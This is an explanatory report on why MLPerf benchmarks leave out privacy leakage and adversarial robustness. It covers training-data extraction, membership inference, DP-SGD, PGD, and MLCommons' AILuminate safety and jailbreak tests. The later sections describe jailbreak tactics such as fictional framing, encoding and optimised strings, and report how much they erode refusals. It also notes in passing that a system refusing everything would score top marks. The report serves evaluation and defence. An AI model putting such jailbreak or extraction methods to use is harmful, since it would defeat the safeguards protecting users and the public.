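# Privacy and Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning Benchmarks: Why MLPerf Leaves Them Out and What Including Them Would Take

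## What performance benchmarks, privacy leakage and adversarial robustness are

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks for how fast computer systems train and run machine learning models. The industry consortium MLCommons runs it, and companies that sell chips, servers and cloud computing submit most of the results. MLPerf Training, the oldest of these benchmarks, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given accuracy on a given dataset. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, each row of the published tables also includes the submitter, the software, the system, the type and number of its processors and accelerators (the chips that do most of the arithmetic), and links to the code and further details. Some results add power consumption. No column covers how much the trained model reveals about the people in its training data or how it responds to inputs designed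 to make it fail.

In the MLPerf round of November 16, 2026, one benchmark was training DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported that 1,024 of NVIDIA's newest processors finished in about four minutes, while 256 of them had needed 16 minutes. Each processor delivered twice the performance of NVIDIA's previous generation at the same scale, according to the company (NVIDIA, 2026). Four minutes is far too short to produce a finished model of that size. Timing stops when the model reaches the benchmark's quality target, the accuracy required for a speed result to count. Training to that point is enough to compare machines.

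Results for running models take a similar form. MLPerf Endpoints tests systems that serve AI agents and checks that the agents still complete their tasks correctly. Koparkar cites a provisional NVIDIA entry that lists the delay before a reply begins, an output of about 41,400 tokens (word pieces) per second and a power draw of about 101 kilowatts.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two machines to train a model on its patients' scans. According to MLCommons' list, MLPerf's training suite included a similar task up to version 4.0, in which a model learned to outline kidneys and tumours in CT scans. The hospital could use such results to judge which machine would finish first, but not whether an outsider could discover whose scans were used by querying the finished model, or whether a slightly altered scan would make the model miss a tumour.

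### Who runs MLPerf and who uses it

MLPerf began in 2018. MLCommons, the consortium that grew out of it, now has more than 125 members and affiliates (MLCommons, 2026). *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the training suite, had authors from Google, Intel, NVIDIA, Stanford, Harvard and a dozen other companies and universities. It acknowledges that MLPerf drew on earlier benchmarks. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium, set the benchmarks for Unix servers, and the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) set them for databases and transaction processing systems. DAWNBench, from 2017, was the first contest with many entrants to score machine learning systems by time to train, the wall-clock time a system needs to reach the quality target. However, it let entrants change so much, including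 the model itself, that it was difficult to compare machines fairly.

MLPerf took its consortium model from the first two and its metric from the third. To deal with DAWNBench's problem, it split entries into two divisions. The closed division fixes the model and procedure so that buyers can compare systems, and the open division lets submitters change the model and procedure.

Twenty-four organisations submitted results to the training round of June 2026, covering 95 systems and thirteen kinds of accelerator. The submitters included chip designers (AMD, NVIDIA), server makers (Dell, Supermicro) and cloud providers (CoreWeave, Oracle). The main audience is their customers. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes the suite as a source of technical information for those buying and tuning AI systems. The working group behind MLCommons' *MLPerf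 Automotive* designs its benchmark for use in requests for information and requests for quotation, in which buyers ask suppliers for specifications and prices. The textbook chapter *Benchmarking AI* notes that manufacturers also rely on such benchmarks to measure the gain from one chip generation to the next and to guide the design of new chips.

### System, model and data

A benchmark can test a system, a model or a dataset, and much of the argument about what MLPerf should report depends on distinguishing these three. *ML Benchmarks*, from the notes for the university course COE 379L, uses these names for the three types of AI benchmark. *Benchmarking AI* uses the same categories but calls the second "algorithmic".

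A system benchmark holds the model and the task fixed and changes the machine. MLPerf's closed division works this way, and the machine with its software is called the "system under test". A model benchmark holds the task and the test data fixed and changes the model, and the hardware matters little. The best-known example is the ImageNet image classification contest, where the error rate of the best entries fell from 25.8% to 3.57% by 2015, according to *Benchmarking AI*. A data benchmark holds the model and the training procedure fixed and compares datasets, or ways of cleaning, labelling and selecting data. *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022), whose co-authors include MLCommons staff, proposed a suite of data benchmarks. The survey *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023) searched for benchmarks of tasks such as data cleaning and found that many of them evaluate models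 instead of data.

Under this scheme, leakage and robustness seem to belong in model and data benchmarks. If a model has memorised someone's phone number, the number is stored in its parameters and stays there when the model moves to a faster machine. A system benchmark may still have reason to report both properties.

Many ways of speeding up training also change the resulting model. Mattson and colleagues give the example of arithmetic with fewer digits. A model trained that way can keep pace with a full-precision one at first and fall behind only after tens of epochs (passes through the training data), and with some number formats it never catches up. MLPerf therefore sets a quality target to stop submitters from gaining speed by training a worse model. MLPerf is a system benchmark, and this target is its only measurement of the model. The target covers accuracy and similar measures of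 output quality but not leakage or robustness, so a speed-up that altered either one without affecting accuracy would pass.

### Privacy leakage

Privacy leakage is information about training data or user inputs that an outsider can learn from a model or from the system serving it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), researchers queried a language model and it reproduced, word for word from its training text, one real person's full name, physical address, email address, phone number and fax number. The researchers had access only to the model's outputs, not to its parameters or training data.

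Ordinary quality measures would not have shown the problem. On average, the training examples did not have a noticeably lower loss (the measure of error that training is designed to reduce) than text the model had never seen, and only the memorised examples stood out.

An attacker can extract personal data without clever prompts. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which researchers prompted the open model GPT-J-6B 5,000 times with only a blank email header. Over three runs, the replies contained an average of 374 distinct email addresses from the Enron corpus, a collection of corporate emails in the model's training data. The researchers counted only addresses they found in that data, since language models also make up addresses that look real. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) includes the same condition in its formal definition,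 which counts an address e as extracted if e is in the training set and appears in the model's output for some prompt p.

*Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Strobel and Shokri, 2022) distinguishes direct from indirect leakage. Direct leakage occurs when an untrusted party gets access to the data itself during training or use, so it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Indirect leakage occurs when that party sees only the model and infers information about the data from it. System-level protections such as access controls, encryption and trusted hardware can stop direct leakage. They don't stop indirect leakage, because the information leaves through the model's normal outputs.

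Membership inference is the basic test for indirect leakage. It tests whether an outsider can tell if a given record was in the training data. Strobel and Shokri describe it as a game in which the developer trains the model either on a dataset that includes a certain person's record or on the same dataset without it. The attacker interacts with the model and guesses which dataset was used. A simple attack is to compute the model's loss on the record and answer "member" if it falls below some threshold, since models tend to do better on examples they were trained on. In the white-box version of the game the attacker can see the model's parameters, and in the black-box version only its predictions. A correct guess can be harmful by itself, because if everyone in the dataset was a patient at a cancer clinic, for example, membership reveals the diagnosis.

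Differential privacy limits how well anyone can play this game. Take a training algorithm M that involves some randomness, and two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, about 2.7 for ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 for ε = 8. In the membership game, if the record is equally likely to have been included or left out and δ is zero, an attacker can guess right at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. That limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8. At ε = 8 the guarantee alone rules out very little, though real attackers may do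 much worse than the limit.

The δ term is an allowance for failure. An algorithm that published each record in full with probability δ would still satisfy the definition, so developers usually keep δ well below one divided by the number of records.

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In ordinary SGD, each step takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (how the loss changes as each parameter changes) and moves the parameters θ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. DP-SGD alters the step as follows:

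1. Draw a random batch of about B examples and compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each one.
2. Clip each gradient to norm C. If its length ‖gᵢ‖ is greater than C, shrink it to exactly C; otherwise leave it alone. As a formula, gᵢ becomes gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
3. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σC, to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by B to get a noisy average, multiply by the learning rate η, and subtract the result from θ.

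With clipping, no single record, however unusual, can change the sum by more than C. The noise is proportional to C, so it makes that change harder to detect. Each step still loses a little privacy, and the developer adds up the loss over the whole run to get a final ε for the chosen δ. A larger σ lowers ε, and more steps raise it.

### Adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model give a wrong output. With image classifiers, the alteration can be almost invisible. Strobel and Shokri attribute this to the shape of the decision boundary, which separates the inputs a model assigns to different classes. The boundary is very complex in modern neural networks, and a very small change in the right direction can push many normal inputs across it. Random noise of the same size usually wouldn't change the output, so the attacker has to search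 for that direction.

A model's robustness depends on the attacker, so any claim about it needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, what they may change and how much computation they may use. For an image classifier, the attacker might know all the model's parameters, be allowed to shift each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, and be allowed to compute 20 gradients per image. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under that attack. If a model gets 94 of 100 clean images right and the attack makes it misclassify 40 of those, its robust accuracy is 54%. This figure is meaningless without the threat model, because an attacker who may replace the whole image can always cause an error.

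The most common defence is to train on attacked inputs. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss L over examples x with correct labels y. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ρ of L(f(x + r), y) ]

Here f is the model with parameters θ, E is the average over examples, r is the attacker's change to the input and ρ is the limit on its size. (Researchers often write this limit as ε and the change as δ. Neither has anything to do with the ε and δ of differential privacy.)

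Finding the exact worst case is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the limit ρ. It computes how the loss changes as the input changes, takes a small step that raises the loss, and moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step went past ρ. It repeats this a fixed number of times. PGD adversarial training runs the search on every batch and then updates the model's parameters on the altered inputs with their original labels. The same search without the parameter update serves as an attack for measuring robust accuracy.

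The best-known attack on language models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to build a weapon. The attacker is rarely confined to small changes. A jailbreak may present the request as fiction, spread it over several messages or attach a string of odd characters that a search program found. There is no correct label to check the reply against, so a person or another model has to judge whether it gave the attacker what they asked for.

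## How MLPerf's rules decide what it can measure

An MLPerf submission contains a speed measurement and an accuracy check, but no attacks. Mattson and colleagues set out the original rules for training, and *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) set out those for inference, which means running a trained model. MLCommons has since revised the rules, and the 2026 rounds show which of the original ones still hold.

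### From a training run to a published time

Suppose a chip maker wants to measure how long its hardware takes to train ResNet-50, an image classifier that was in the suite for its first several years. The model trains on 1.28 million images from ImageNet, a public dataset that also has 50,000 validation images kept out of training.

MLPerf provides a reference implementation, a working program that defines the model and the training procedure. A chip maker can rewrite this program for its own hardware if the operations stay mathematically equivalent. It may change only a few settings, mainly the batch size and the learning-rate schedule. Large systems need large batches to keep all their chips busy, but these make learning less efficient. Mattson and colleagues report that ResNet-50 reached its target in about 64 epochs with batches of roughly 4,000 images, and could need more than 80 with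 batches of 16,000.

The clock starts when the system first touches the training or validation data. It stops when the model reaches the quality target on the validation images (74.9% in the first round and 75.9% in the second). The measured time includes the accuracy checks during training, but excludes starting up the machines, converting the images to a convenient file format, and the first 20 minutes of setting up the model.

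Training time varies between runs because training starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order. The original rules therefore required five runs for vision tasks and ten for everything else, and MLPerf dropped the fastest and slowest and averaged the rest. For a later version, Dell Technologies lists minimums ranging from 3 runs for a large language model to 40 for medical image segmentation. MLCommons puts the error that remains after averaging at very roughly ±2.5% for imaging benchmarks and ±5% for the others.

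The chip maker then submits a description of its system, the logs of every run and all the code needed to repeat them. Other participants review the entry. If they find a violation, the chip maker can fix it and resubmit. It can also adopt a competitor's settings during the review and run again, if it changes nothing else. Software checks whether the model learned suspiciously fast compared with the reference. If it did, MLCommons adjusts the time to match the expected number of epochs. The published result is one time per benchmark, with no overall score, since any weighting of the benchmarks would suit some buyers better than others.

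The 2026 rounds work in much the same way with larger models. In the June round, 8,192 processors trained DeepSeek-V3 to its target in 2.02 minutes, according to NVIDIA (2026). That target is a validation loss of 3.6. MLCommons (2026) also fixes details of how the model works internally, such as limiting each token to at most four nodes (the separate computers in the system). Koparkar reports that the November round, Training v6.1, covered language models, image generation, recommendation and reinforcement learning. Google (2026) published ten results in that round, on its own chips and NVIDIA's.

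### From a trained model to a published speed

For inference, MLPerf supplies nearly everything except the system under test. It provides the reference model with its trained parameters (the weights), the data, a script that scores accuracy and a load generator. The load generator is a program that imitates users by sending queries and timing the replies. For ResNet-50 under the original rules, a submission went as follows:

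1. The submitter prepares the weights for its hardware. The reference stores them as 32-bit numbers, and the submitter may convert them to a shorter format such as 8-bit integers. This is called quantization. MLPerf provides a small, fixed set of calibration images for tuning the conversion.
2. The load generator runs in accuracy mode. It sends the whole dataset, and the script compares the answers with the correct labels.
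3. The load generator runs in performance mode. In the "server" scenario, which imitates a busy website, it sends at least 270,336 queries at random intervals, and no more than 1% of the replies may take longer than 15 milliseconds. The score is the highest number of queries per second that the system can handle within that limit. The submitter does this five times and reports the lowest score.
4. The submitter uploads its code, logs and system description for validation tests and peer review.

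The pass mark in step 2 is 99% of the reference model's accuracy. The reference ResNet-50 scores 76.46%, so a submission needs 75.70%. The reference gets about 38,230 of the 50,000 validation images right and a submission must get about 37,850 right, so it can misclassify about 380 more images than the reference.

The accuracy check depends only on the total number of images classified correctly. A quantized model could get 5,000 images wrong that the reference model got right, get 4,700 right that the reference got wrong, and still pass. It would also pass however badly it did on slightly altered images, because the load generator never sends any.

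Reddi and colleagues note that no single accuracy threshold suits every use, since giving up 1% of accuracy to halve the cost is sensible for identifying cat photos but risky for detecting pedestrians. They asked users and practitioners what accuracy each task needed, and widened the margin to 2% for MobileNet, a small model for phones that lost more accuracy when quantized.

The validation tests check for cheating. Performance mode normally doesn't record the system's answers, so a dishonest submitter could return meaningless answers quickly. One test therefore records a random sample of answers and compares them with those from the accuracy run. Others change the random seed that determines the queries, or swap in a different dataset. In the first round, the tests and reviewers found about 40 issues in roughly 180 closed-division results, and MLPerf released 166 of those results. *MLPerf-Inference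 Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) also lets auditors examine anything that looks suspicious. MLPerf therefore has a threat model, but it covers only submitters trying to fool the benchmark, not outsiders attacking the model.

### Quantization, caching and speculative decoding since 2019

Quantization is still largely up to the submitter. The original inference rules approved formats as short as 4 bits. In the June 2026 training round, AMD trained one Llama model entirely in a 4-bit format. With a larger one, it had to switch to 8 bits partway through to meet the quality target, because the model was no longer converging properly. A contributor to the inference rules, nvashutoshd (2025), proposed a list of details that submitters would have to give about calibration and quantization.

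Reddi and colleagues banned submitters from caching (storing and reusing answers or intermediate results), though they acknowledged that real services do this all the time. Google Translate, for example, doesn't retranslate "I love you" for every user. They banned it because the benefit varies greatly between applications and because a large system could store the benchmark's whole dataset. To enforce the ban, they compared a system's speed on repeated queries with its speed on unique ones.

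Language models make a complete ban on caching hard to apply. A chatbot has to process the whole conversation again at every turn unless the system keeps its intermediate results, known as the KV cache. According to NVIDIA (2026), the workloads in Endpoints v1.0 involve agents whose conversation histories grow with each turn. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* lists "KV-aware routing" among the sources of that round's speed gains, which usually means choosing a machine for each query partly by what that machine's KV cache already holds. MLPerf therefore now seems to accept some reuse of intermediate results. The 2019 ban on reusing complete answers may still apply, but MLCommons' articles on Inference v6.0 and Endpoints don't mention caching.

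Speculative decoding is a newer technique in which a small predictor proposes the next few tokens and the main model checks them together, keeping those that pass. This is faster than producing tokens one at a time. MLCommons (2026) first standardized the technique in Inference v6.0, for one workload, DeepSeek-R1 under tight time limits. All submitters must use the model's official predictor with the same settings. They may not retrain or quantize it, or artificially change how often the main model accepts the predicted tokens. This extends the old ban on retraining to a component that didn't exist when MLPerf began.

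In autumn 2026, Inference v6.1 added tests of agents and of systems that look up documents before answering, according to *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS* (Hart, 2026). Also that autumn, Endpoints made the system under test a web address to which the load generator sends queries, so a company can test a cloud service in the same way as its own servers. MLCommons (2026) says peer review and audits remain in place. The metrics are still accuracy, delay and output speed.

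### The reasons MLPerf's designers gave

Mattson and colleagues set out five goals for MLPerf:

- fair comparison of competing systems that still encourages innovation
- faster progress in machine learning through fair and useful measurement
- reproducible results
- usefulness to both companies and researchers
- costs low enough for everyone to take part

Privacy and security aren't on this list, and neither founding paper explains why. The section on "robust quality targets" in Reddi and colleagues' paper is about how much accuracy a quantized model must keep, not adversarial robustness.

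More recent statements of purpose are similar. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* refers to performance and to the fairness and accuracy of the benchmarks. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* describes the aim as representative, reproducible measurement of performance that is neutral between chip designs. MLCommons says the Endpoints group's mission is a "trusted, open, fair, and reproducible" benchmark of performance.

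MLCommons doesn't seem to have published any explanation for leaving privacy and robustness tests out of MLPerf. It names safety among its aims, alongside accuracy, speed and efficiency, and may have left such tests to its working group on AI risk and reliability, which is separate from the MLPerf groups. That would be a sensible reason, but this is only a guess. The designers did give reasons for individual rules, all to do with speed, fairness, reproducibility or cost. The effects of those rules on privacy and robustness have to be inferred.

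### What each rule excludes

A closed-division training entry must use the reference's model, starting parameters, optimiser (the method for updating parameters), training schedule and data handling. DP-SGD breaks this rule because its clipping and noise change the update. It may also break the rule on data order, because the usual privacy calculation assumes that each example enters a batch by chance, while ordinary training goes through a shuffled list. PGD adversarial training can keep the same optimiser, but it breaks the rule on data handling because it replaces the training images with altered ones.

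The stated purpose of the rules is to give every machine the same work. If one submitter trained on adversarially altered images and another on ordinary ones, readers could learn little about their chips from the difference in their training times.

The rule still seems to be in force, although MLCommons now describes it more loosely. In late 2024, MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* page required the same model and optimiser as the reference. The current version mentions only the model and refers readers to the official rules for other requirements. In practice, submitters have little freedom. For a language benchmark in Training v5.1, AMD could adjust only the batch size, learning rate and warm-up length, and its model still had to learn at about the same rate as the reference. None of these settings would let a submitter set a clipping limit or a noise level.

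Mattson and colleagues set MLPerf's quality targets close to the best known results for each model. High targets help catch shortcuts that hurt accuracy late in training, and they reduce the variation in training times between runs. However, the noise in DP-SGD usually lowers accuracy, so a private model may never reach a target like 75.9%. MLPerf would then have no training time to report for that model, however fast the hardware was.

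This explanation is weaker for the newest benchmarks. Training in the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark starts from a checkpoint (a saved, partly trained model) and ends within minutes, at a loss far above that of a finished model. AMD likewise describes its v5.1 benchmark as an early part of training. A private run might well reach a target like that, but a buyer would probably learn very little from a leakage test on the resulting model, because most of the information in it would come from the checkpoint and it would have had only minutes to memorise the benchmark's own data.

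MLPerf uses public datasets so that anyone can take part and reproduce the results. Membership inference reveals nothing secret about such data, because anyone can download the kidney tumour dataset, for example, and check whether it contains a particular scan.

Leakage can still be measured. A tester could train a model on a random half of ImageNet and see whether an attack can distinguish that half from the other. The closed division doesn't allow this, since everyone must train on the same data. Public data can also contain real personal information. Some of the language benchmarks use C4, a large collection of web pages, and a model that outputs someone's address from an obscure page makes that address easier to find.

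In closed-division inference, every submitter starts with the same trained model and may not retrain it or prune it (remove parts of it). Every copy therefore holds the same memorised data, and a small change to an image that fools one copy will usually fool the others. Quantization can introduce differences, but leakage or robustness scores would otherwise be almost identical across submissions, so they wouldn't help anyone choose between machines. This rule probably explains more than any other why MLPerf leaves out privacy and robustness.

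Reddi and colleagues banned retraining mainly for comparability. They also worried that unrestricted changes to models would put companies with less expertise and fewer training resources at a disadvantage. They admitted that the ban might not reflect how companies deploy models and said they might relax it. In a September 2025 example from AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf*, the company pruned and fine-tuned a Llama model with 405 billion parameters to make it run faster. If a customer deploys a model modified this way, its leakage and robustness may differ from the reference model's, and closed-division results don't cover it.

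Shared weights also can't explain why MLPerf doesn't test for leaks from the serving system. Whether one customer's prompt can reach another customer depends on the submitter's software, so results could differ widely between submitters. None of the stated rules prevents testing for such leaks.

Attack tests take more computation than accuracy checks, though how much more depends on the model. For example, a 20-step PGD attack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes roughly 60 times the computation of an ordinary accuracy check. Each step needs a forward pass through the model to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

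The accuracy check is a tiny part of the benchmark. Training ResNet-50 for 64 epochs means processing about 82 million images forwards and backwards. By the same arithmetic, the attack would add a little over 1% to the computation of a single training run. The extra work is therefore a poor reason for leaving a basic robustness test out of the original image benchmark. It is a better reason for leaving one out of the inference benchmarks, where some chips can't compute gradients and someone would have to prepare the attacked images on other hardware.

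MLCommons already limits some accuracy testing of large language models to save computation. Its benchmark of GPT-OSS 120B measures accuracy on three sets of difficult questions, with answers of up to 32,768 tokens. It measures speed on an easier task, summarising health articles, and a separate test checks that the system is still accurate in performance mode. That test uses only one of the three question sets because using all three would be "too computationally expensive". A thorough search for jailbreaks may need many attempts per request and a way to judge each reply. The strongest membership tests need even more computation, as they usually involve training many copies of the model, with and without particular records.

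### Whether the open division could accept a private or robust model

MLPerf's written rules already allow private and adversarially robust training methods in the open division. According to the late-2024 page from MLCommons, the open division for training allows "any ML approach that can reach the target quality". DP-SGD and adversarial training both qualify if the model reaches that target, although submitters must keep the same dataset and quality measure. The open division for inference is looser because submitters may retrain the model and set a different quality target. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 that scored below 75.70% on ordinary images would therefore be eligible.

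According to MLCommons, an open-division row in the published table can add the model used and "arbitrary notes from submitter" to the usual columns. A company could report its ε or its robust accuracy in the notes. Reviewers could read the code to confirm that it clipped gradients and added noise, but MLPerf has no standard test to confirm the value of ε and no standard attack to check the robust accuracy.

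Suppose two companies each train a ResNet-50 with differential privacy, one in 60 minutes with ε = 8 and the other in 90 minutes with ε = 3. The times alone don't show which company has the better machine, because the first company's weaker privacy guarantee needs less noise, which usually lets the model reach the target accuracy sooner.

Either result is also hard to compare with an ordinary one. Reddi and colleagues warn that open submissions are generally not directly comparable with closed ones or with each other. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares results to point out differences in division. They also forbid comparisons with results from outside MLPerf, so the two companies couldn't compare their times with those in research papers on private training. When AMD entered a video-generation result in the open division of Inference v6.0, the news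 site The Decoder cautioned that this limited direct comparison.

Companies use the open division mostly to show that they can go faster. It received 429 of the 595 valid results in the first inference round, some of them with 4-bit quantization. NAND Research reports that in v6.0 the cloud provider Lambda used the division for a new way of routing work inside GPT-OSS 120B, which cut the longest delays before a reply by 31%. A private or robust model would normally make a machine look slower, so a company that sells machines has little reason to enter one.

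AlgoPerf, another MLCommons benchmark, is closer to what private training would need. It fixes the model, hardware and software and compares training algorithms, which is roughly the reverse of MLPerf's closed division. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports that one of the winning algorithms in AlgoPerf's first competition sped up training by about 30%. In a contest like that, DP-SGD and ordinary training could at least run on the same machine, and the difference in time would show how much privacy slows training. Before machines could be compared, submitters would have to agree on the same ε, δ and method of calculating them, or on the same attack, which MLPerf's open division doesn't require.

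## How benchmark bodies have measured power, safety, security and privacy

MLCommons has measured properties other than speed in two ways. It added power consumption to MLPerf, where submitters measure it during the usual speed test. For safety and resistance to attack, it built a separate suite called AILuminate, which tests chat models and doesn't measure their speed. It divides its working groups the same way, listing the Power group under MLPerf and the safety, security and privacy groups under "AI Risk & Reliability".

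### Power: an extra reading from the same run

More than 20 organisations developed the power rules, which Tschand, Rajan and colleagues (2024), in *MLPerf Power*, describe in detail. For a server running a trained model, the procedure is:

1. The submitter plugs the server into an approved power analyser (an accurate external meter) and connects the meter to a second computer, the "director". The server and the director synchronise their clocks.
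2. A trial run finds the highest current and voltage the workload needs. The submitter then fixes the meter's range to suit those peaks, which makes its readings more accurate.
3. The director tells the server to start MLPerf's load generator, which sends the usual queries. Meanwhile, the director logs the server's power draw with time stamps.
4. The power figure is the average of the readings from the timed part of the run. If the workload takes less than 60 seconds, it repeats until it has run that long.

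Dividing speed in samples per second by power in watts gives energy efficiency in samples per joule. On one large data-centre system, the image classifier ResNet used 8.7 millijoules per image, which is about 115 images per joule.

Training needs a different method because nobody can put a meter on every machine in a cluster with over 10,000 processors. Submitters instead use readings from the cluster's own monitoring system. They may estimate the power draw of the network switches if they explain how. MLPerf's software takes the start and stop times from the ordinary performance log and adds up the energy used between them:

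E = Σᵢ ∫ Pᵢ(t) dt, from t_start to t_stop

Here Pᵢ(t) is the power draw of computer or switch i at time t. The energy and training time therefore come from the same run.

Power fitted MLPerf's rules well. Measuring it doesn't change the model, the data or the quality target, so a closed-division entry with a power figure is still comparable with one without. Reviewers can check the power logs along with the rest of the submission. A joule is the same unit on every machine, and SPEC's earlier work had already given the server industry approved meters.

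Energy use depends on the system under test. Tschand and colleagues looked at entries that fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 70B on clusters of different sizes. The largest cluster, with 64 times as many accelerators as the smallest, finished in 93% less time but used 3.8 times as much energy. A buyer who saw only the training times would not know about the extra energy use.

MLPerf's power measurement is far from complete. It includes the fans inside an air-cooled server but not liquid cooling that the building provides, which probably makes liquid-cooled systems look more efficient than they are. Switches are hard to measure because cloud companies often don't want competitors to learn how their networks are laid out. Take-up has also been very uneven, with training accounting for only 12 of the 1,841 power results that Tschand and colleagues analysed. MLPerf evidently doesn't require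 a measurement to be perfect or widely used before adding it, as long as submitters document what they did.

The paper reports how much energy efficiency systems lost when a model had to meet a stricter accuracy target, and a buyer might want similar information about privacy or robustness. MLPerf has run the language model BERT at two quality targets, 99% and 99.9% of the reference model's accuracy. On average, data-centre systems handled about half as many samples per joule at the stricter target, which ruled out 8-bit integers, so submitters had to use 16-bit numbers. Chips that supported an 8-bit floating-point format then narrowed the gap, and newer entries at 99.9% were about 85% as efficient as those at 99%.

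### AILuminate: a separate test of chat models

MLCommons released AILuminate v1.0, a safety benchmark for large language models, on December 4, 2024. Peter Mattson, the founder and president of MLCommons, was also the lead author of the paper that introduced MLPerf's training suite. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), Mattson justified the benchmark by saying that companies were adding AI to their products but had "no standardized way of evaluating product safety".

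AILuminate sends a chat system prompts that invite a harmful reply and counts how often it gives one. MLCommons calls the chat system a "system under test", as in MLPerf, but here the phrase refers to the model and any safety filters around it, not the hardware. The prompts cover twelve categories of hazard:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes and sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical and nuclear ones
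- suicide and self-harm
- hate
- defamation
- privacy
- intellectual property
- sexual content
- specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice

For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 public practice prompts and another 12,000 that it keeps private for the official test. If developers could see the official prompts, they could train their models to refuse exactly those. The prompts imitate two kinds of user, one naive and one who knows the subject and asks explicitly. A group of language models tuned for the job judges whether each reply breaks the rules for its category.

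MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that by mid-2026 the AILuminate family had 59,624 prompts and had tested 109 models. The safety benchmark was still at v1.0, with public results in English and French. Each test is one prompt and one reply, so the benchmark misses harms that develop over a long conversation.

Grades depend mostly on how a system compares with a reference system chosen by MLCommons. For example, if the reference gives violating replies to 10% of prompts, a system with a rate of 12% gets "Good" and one with a rate of 35% gets "Poor". Only the top grade has an absolute threshold, which is 0.1% violating replies. The percentages in the table are the boundaries from the jailbreak test that MLCommons built on top of AILuminate. They imply that the reference system gave violating replies about 15.4% of the time.

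| Grade | Violating replies compared with the reference | Share of violating replies in the jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | (absolute threshold) | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | less than half as many | 0.1% to 7.7% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | more than 3 times as many | over 46.3% |

A grade of "Good" is therefore relative to the market. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a competitive level of safety for a general-purpose chatbot, given the state of the art. A system with that grade can still give a violating reply to more than one in five of these prompts. By contrast, a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 3 means the same thing whatever other companies achieve.

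The scoring also gives no credit for being useful, so a chat system that refused every request would get "Excellent". Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, tries to avoid this in a newer index. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score that reflects both how reliably models refuse harmful requests and whether they still answer harmless ones. The score combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common attacks. Like MLCommons, the company has published safety as a separate index.

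### The jailbreak test

The AILuminate safety test doesn't try to trick the model. MLCommons added attacks in October 2025 with v0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, a draft release. The method starts with a baseline, because a tester can't tell whether a jailbreak worked without knowing how the model responds to the plain request. MLCommons takes 1,200 prompts from AILuminate's public set and records the share of replies that are safe. It then rewrites every prompt with every one of its attack tactics, sends the rewritten prompts, and has the same evaluator judge the replies. The main result is the difference:

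resilience gap = safe rate on plain prompts − safe rate under attack

Some jailbreak tactics wrap the request in a template, and others encode it or use a search program to find wording that gets an unsafe reply. Goel and colleagues tested 39 text systems. On average, 79.9% of replies were safe on plain prompts and 60.1% under attack, a gap of about 20 percentage points. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, three systems got "Very Good" on plain prompts, but none did better than "Good" under attack. Thirty-five systems received a lower grade under attack, six of them by two grades. A smaller test of five systems that accept both images and text found a gap of about 25 points.

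These results show that the attacks work on a wide range of models. They don't help anyone choose a model, because MLCommons tested only models with publicly available weights and withheld their names. The results also depend heavily on the choice of tactics, because every tactic counts equally and adding weak ones makes all systems look more resilient. In a check against known answers, the evaluator missed 17.1% of violating replies and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. MLCommons warns that these error rates are too high for high-stakes decisions.

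MLCommons planned to release v1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, but its site still listed v0.5 in June.

Even within AILuminate, MLCommons keeps safety and jailbreak resistance as separate benchmarks. Goel and colleagues explain that a system can be strong in one but not the other, and that developers often treat resistance to attack separately from a model's basic alignment. The two benchmarks are linked by the same prompts, evaluator and grade boundaries, so their results are directly comparable. MLPerf Power has a similar link to MLPerf's speed tests, but AILuminate has no such link to MLPerf.

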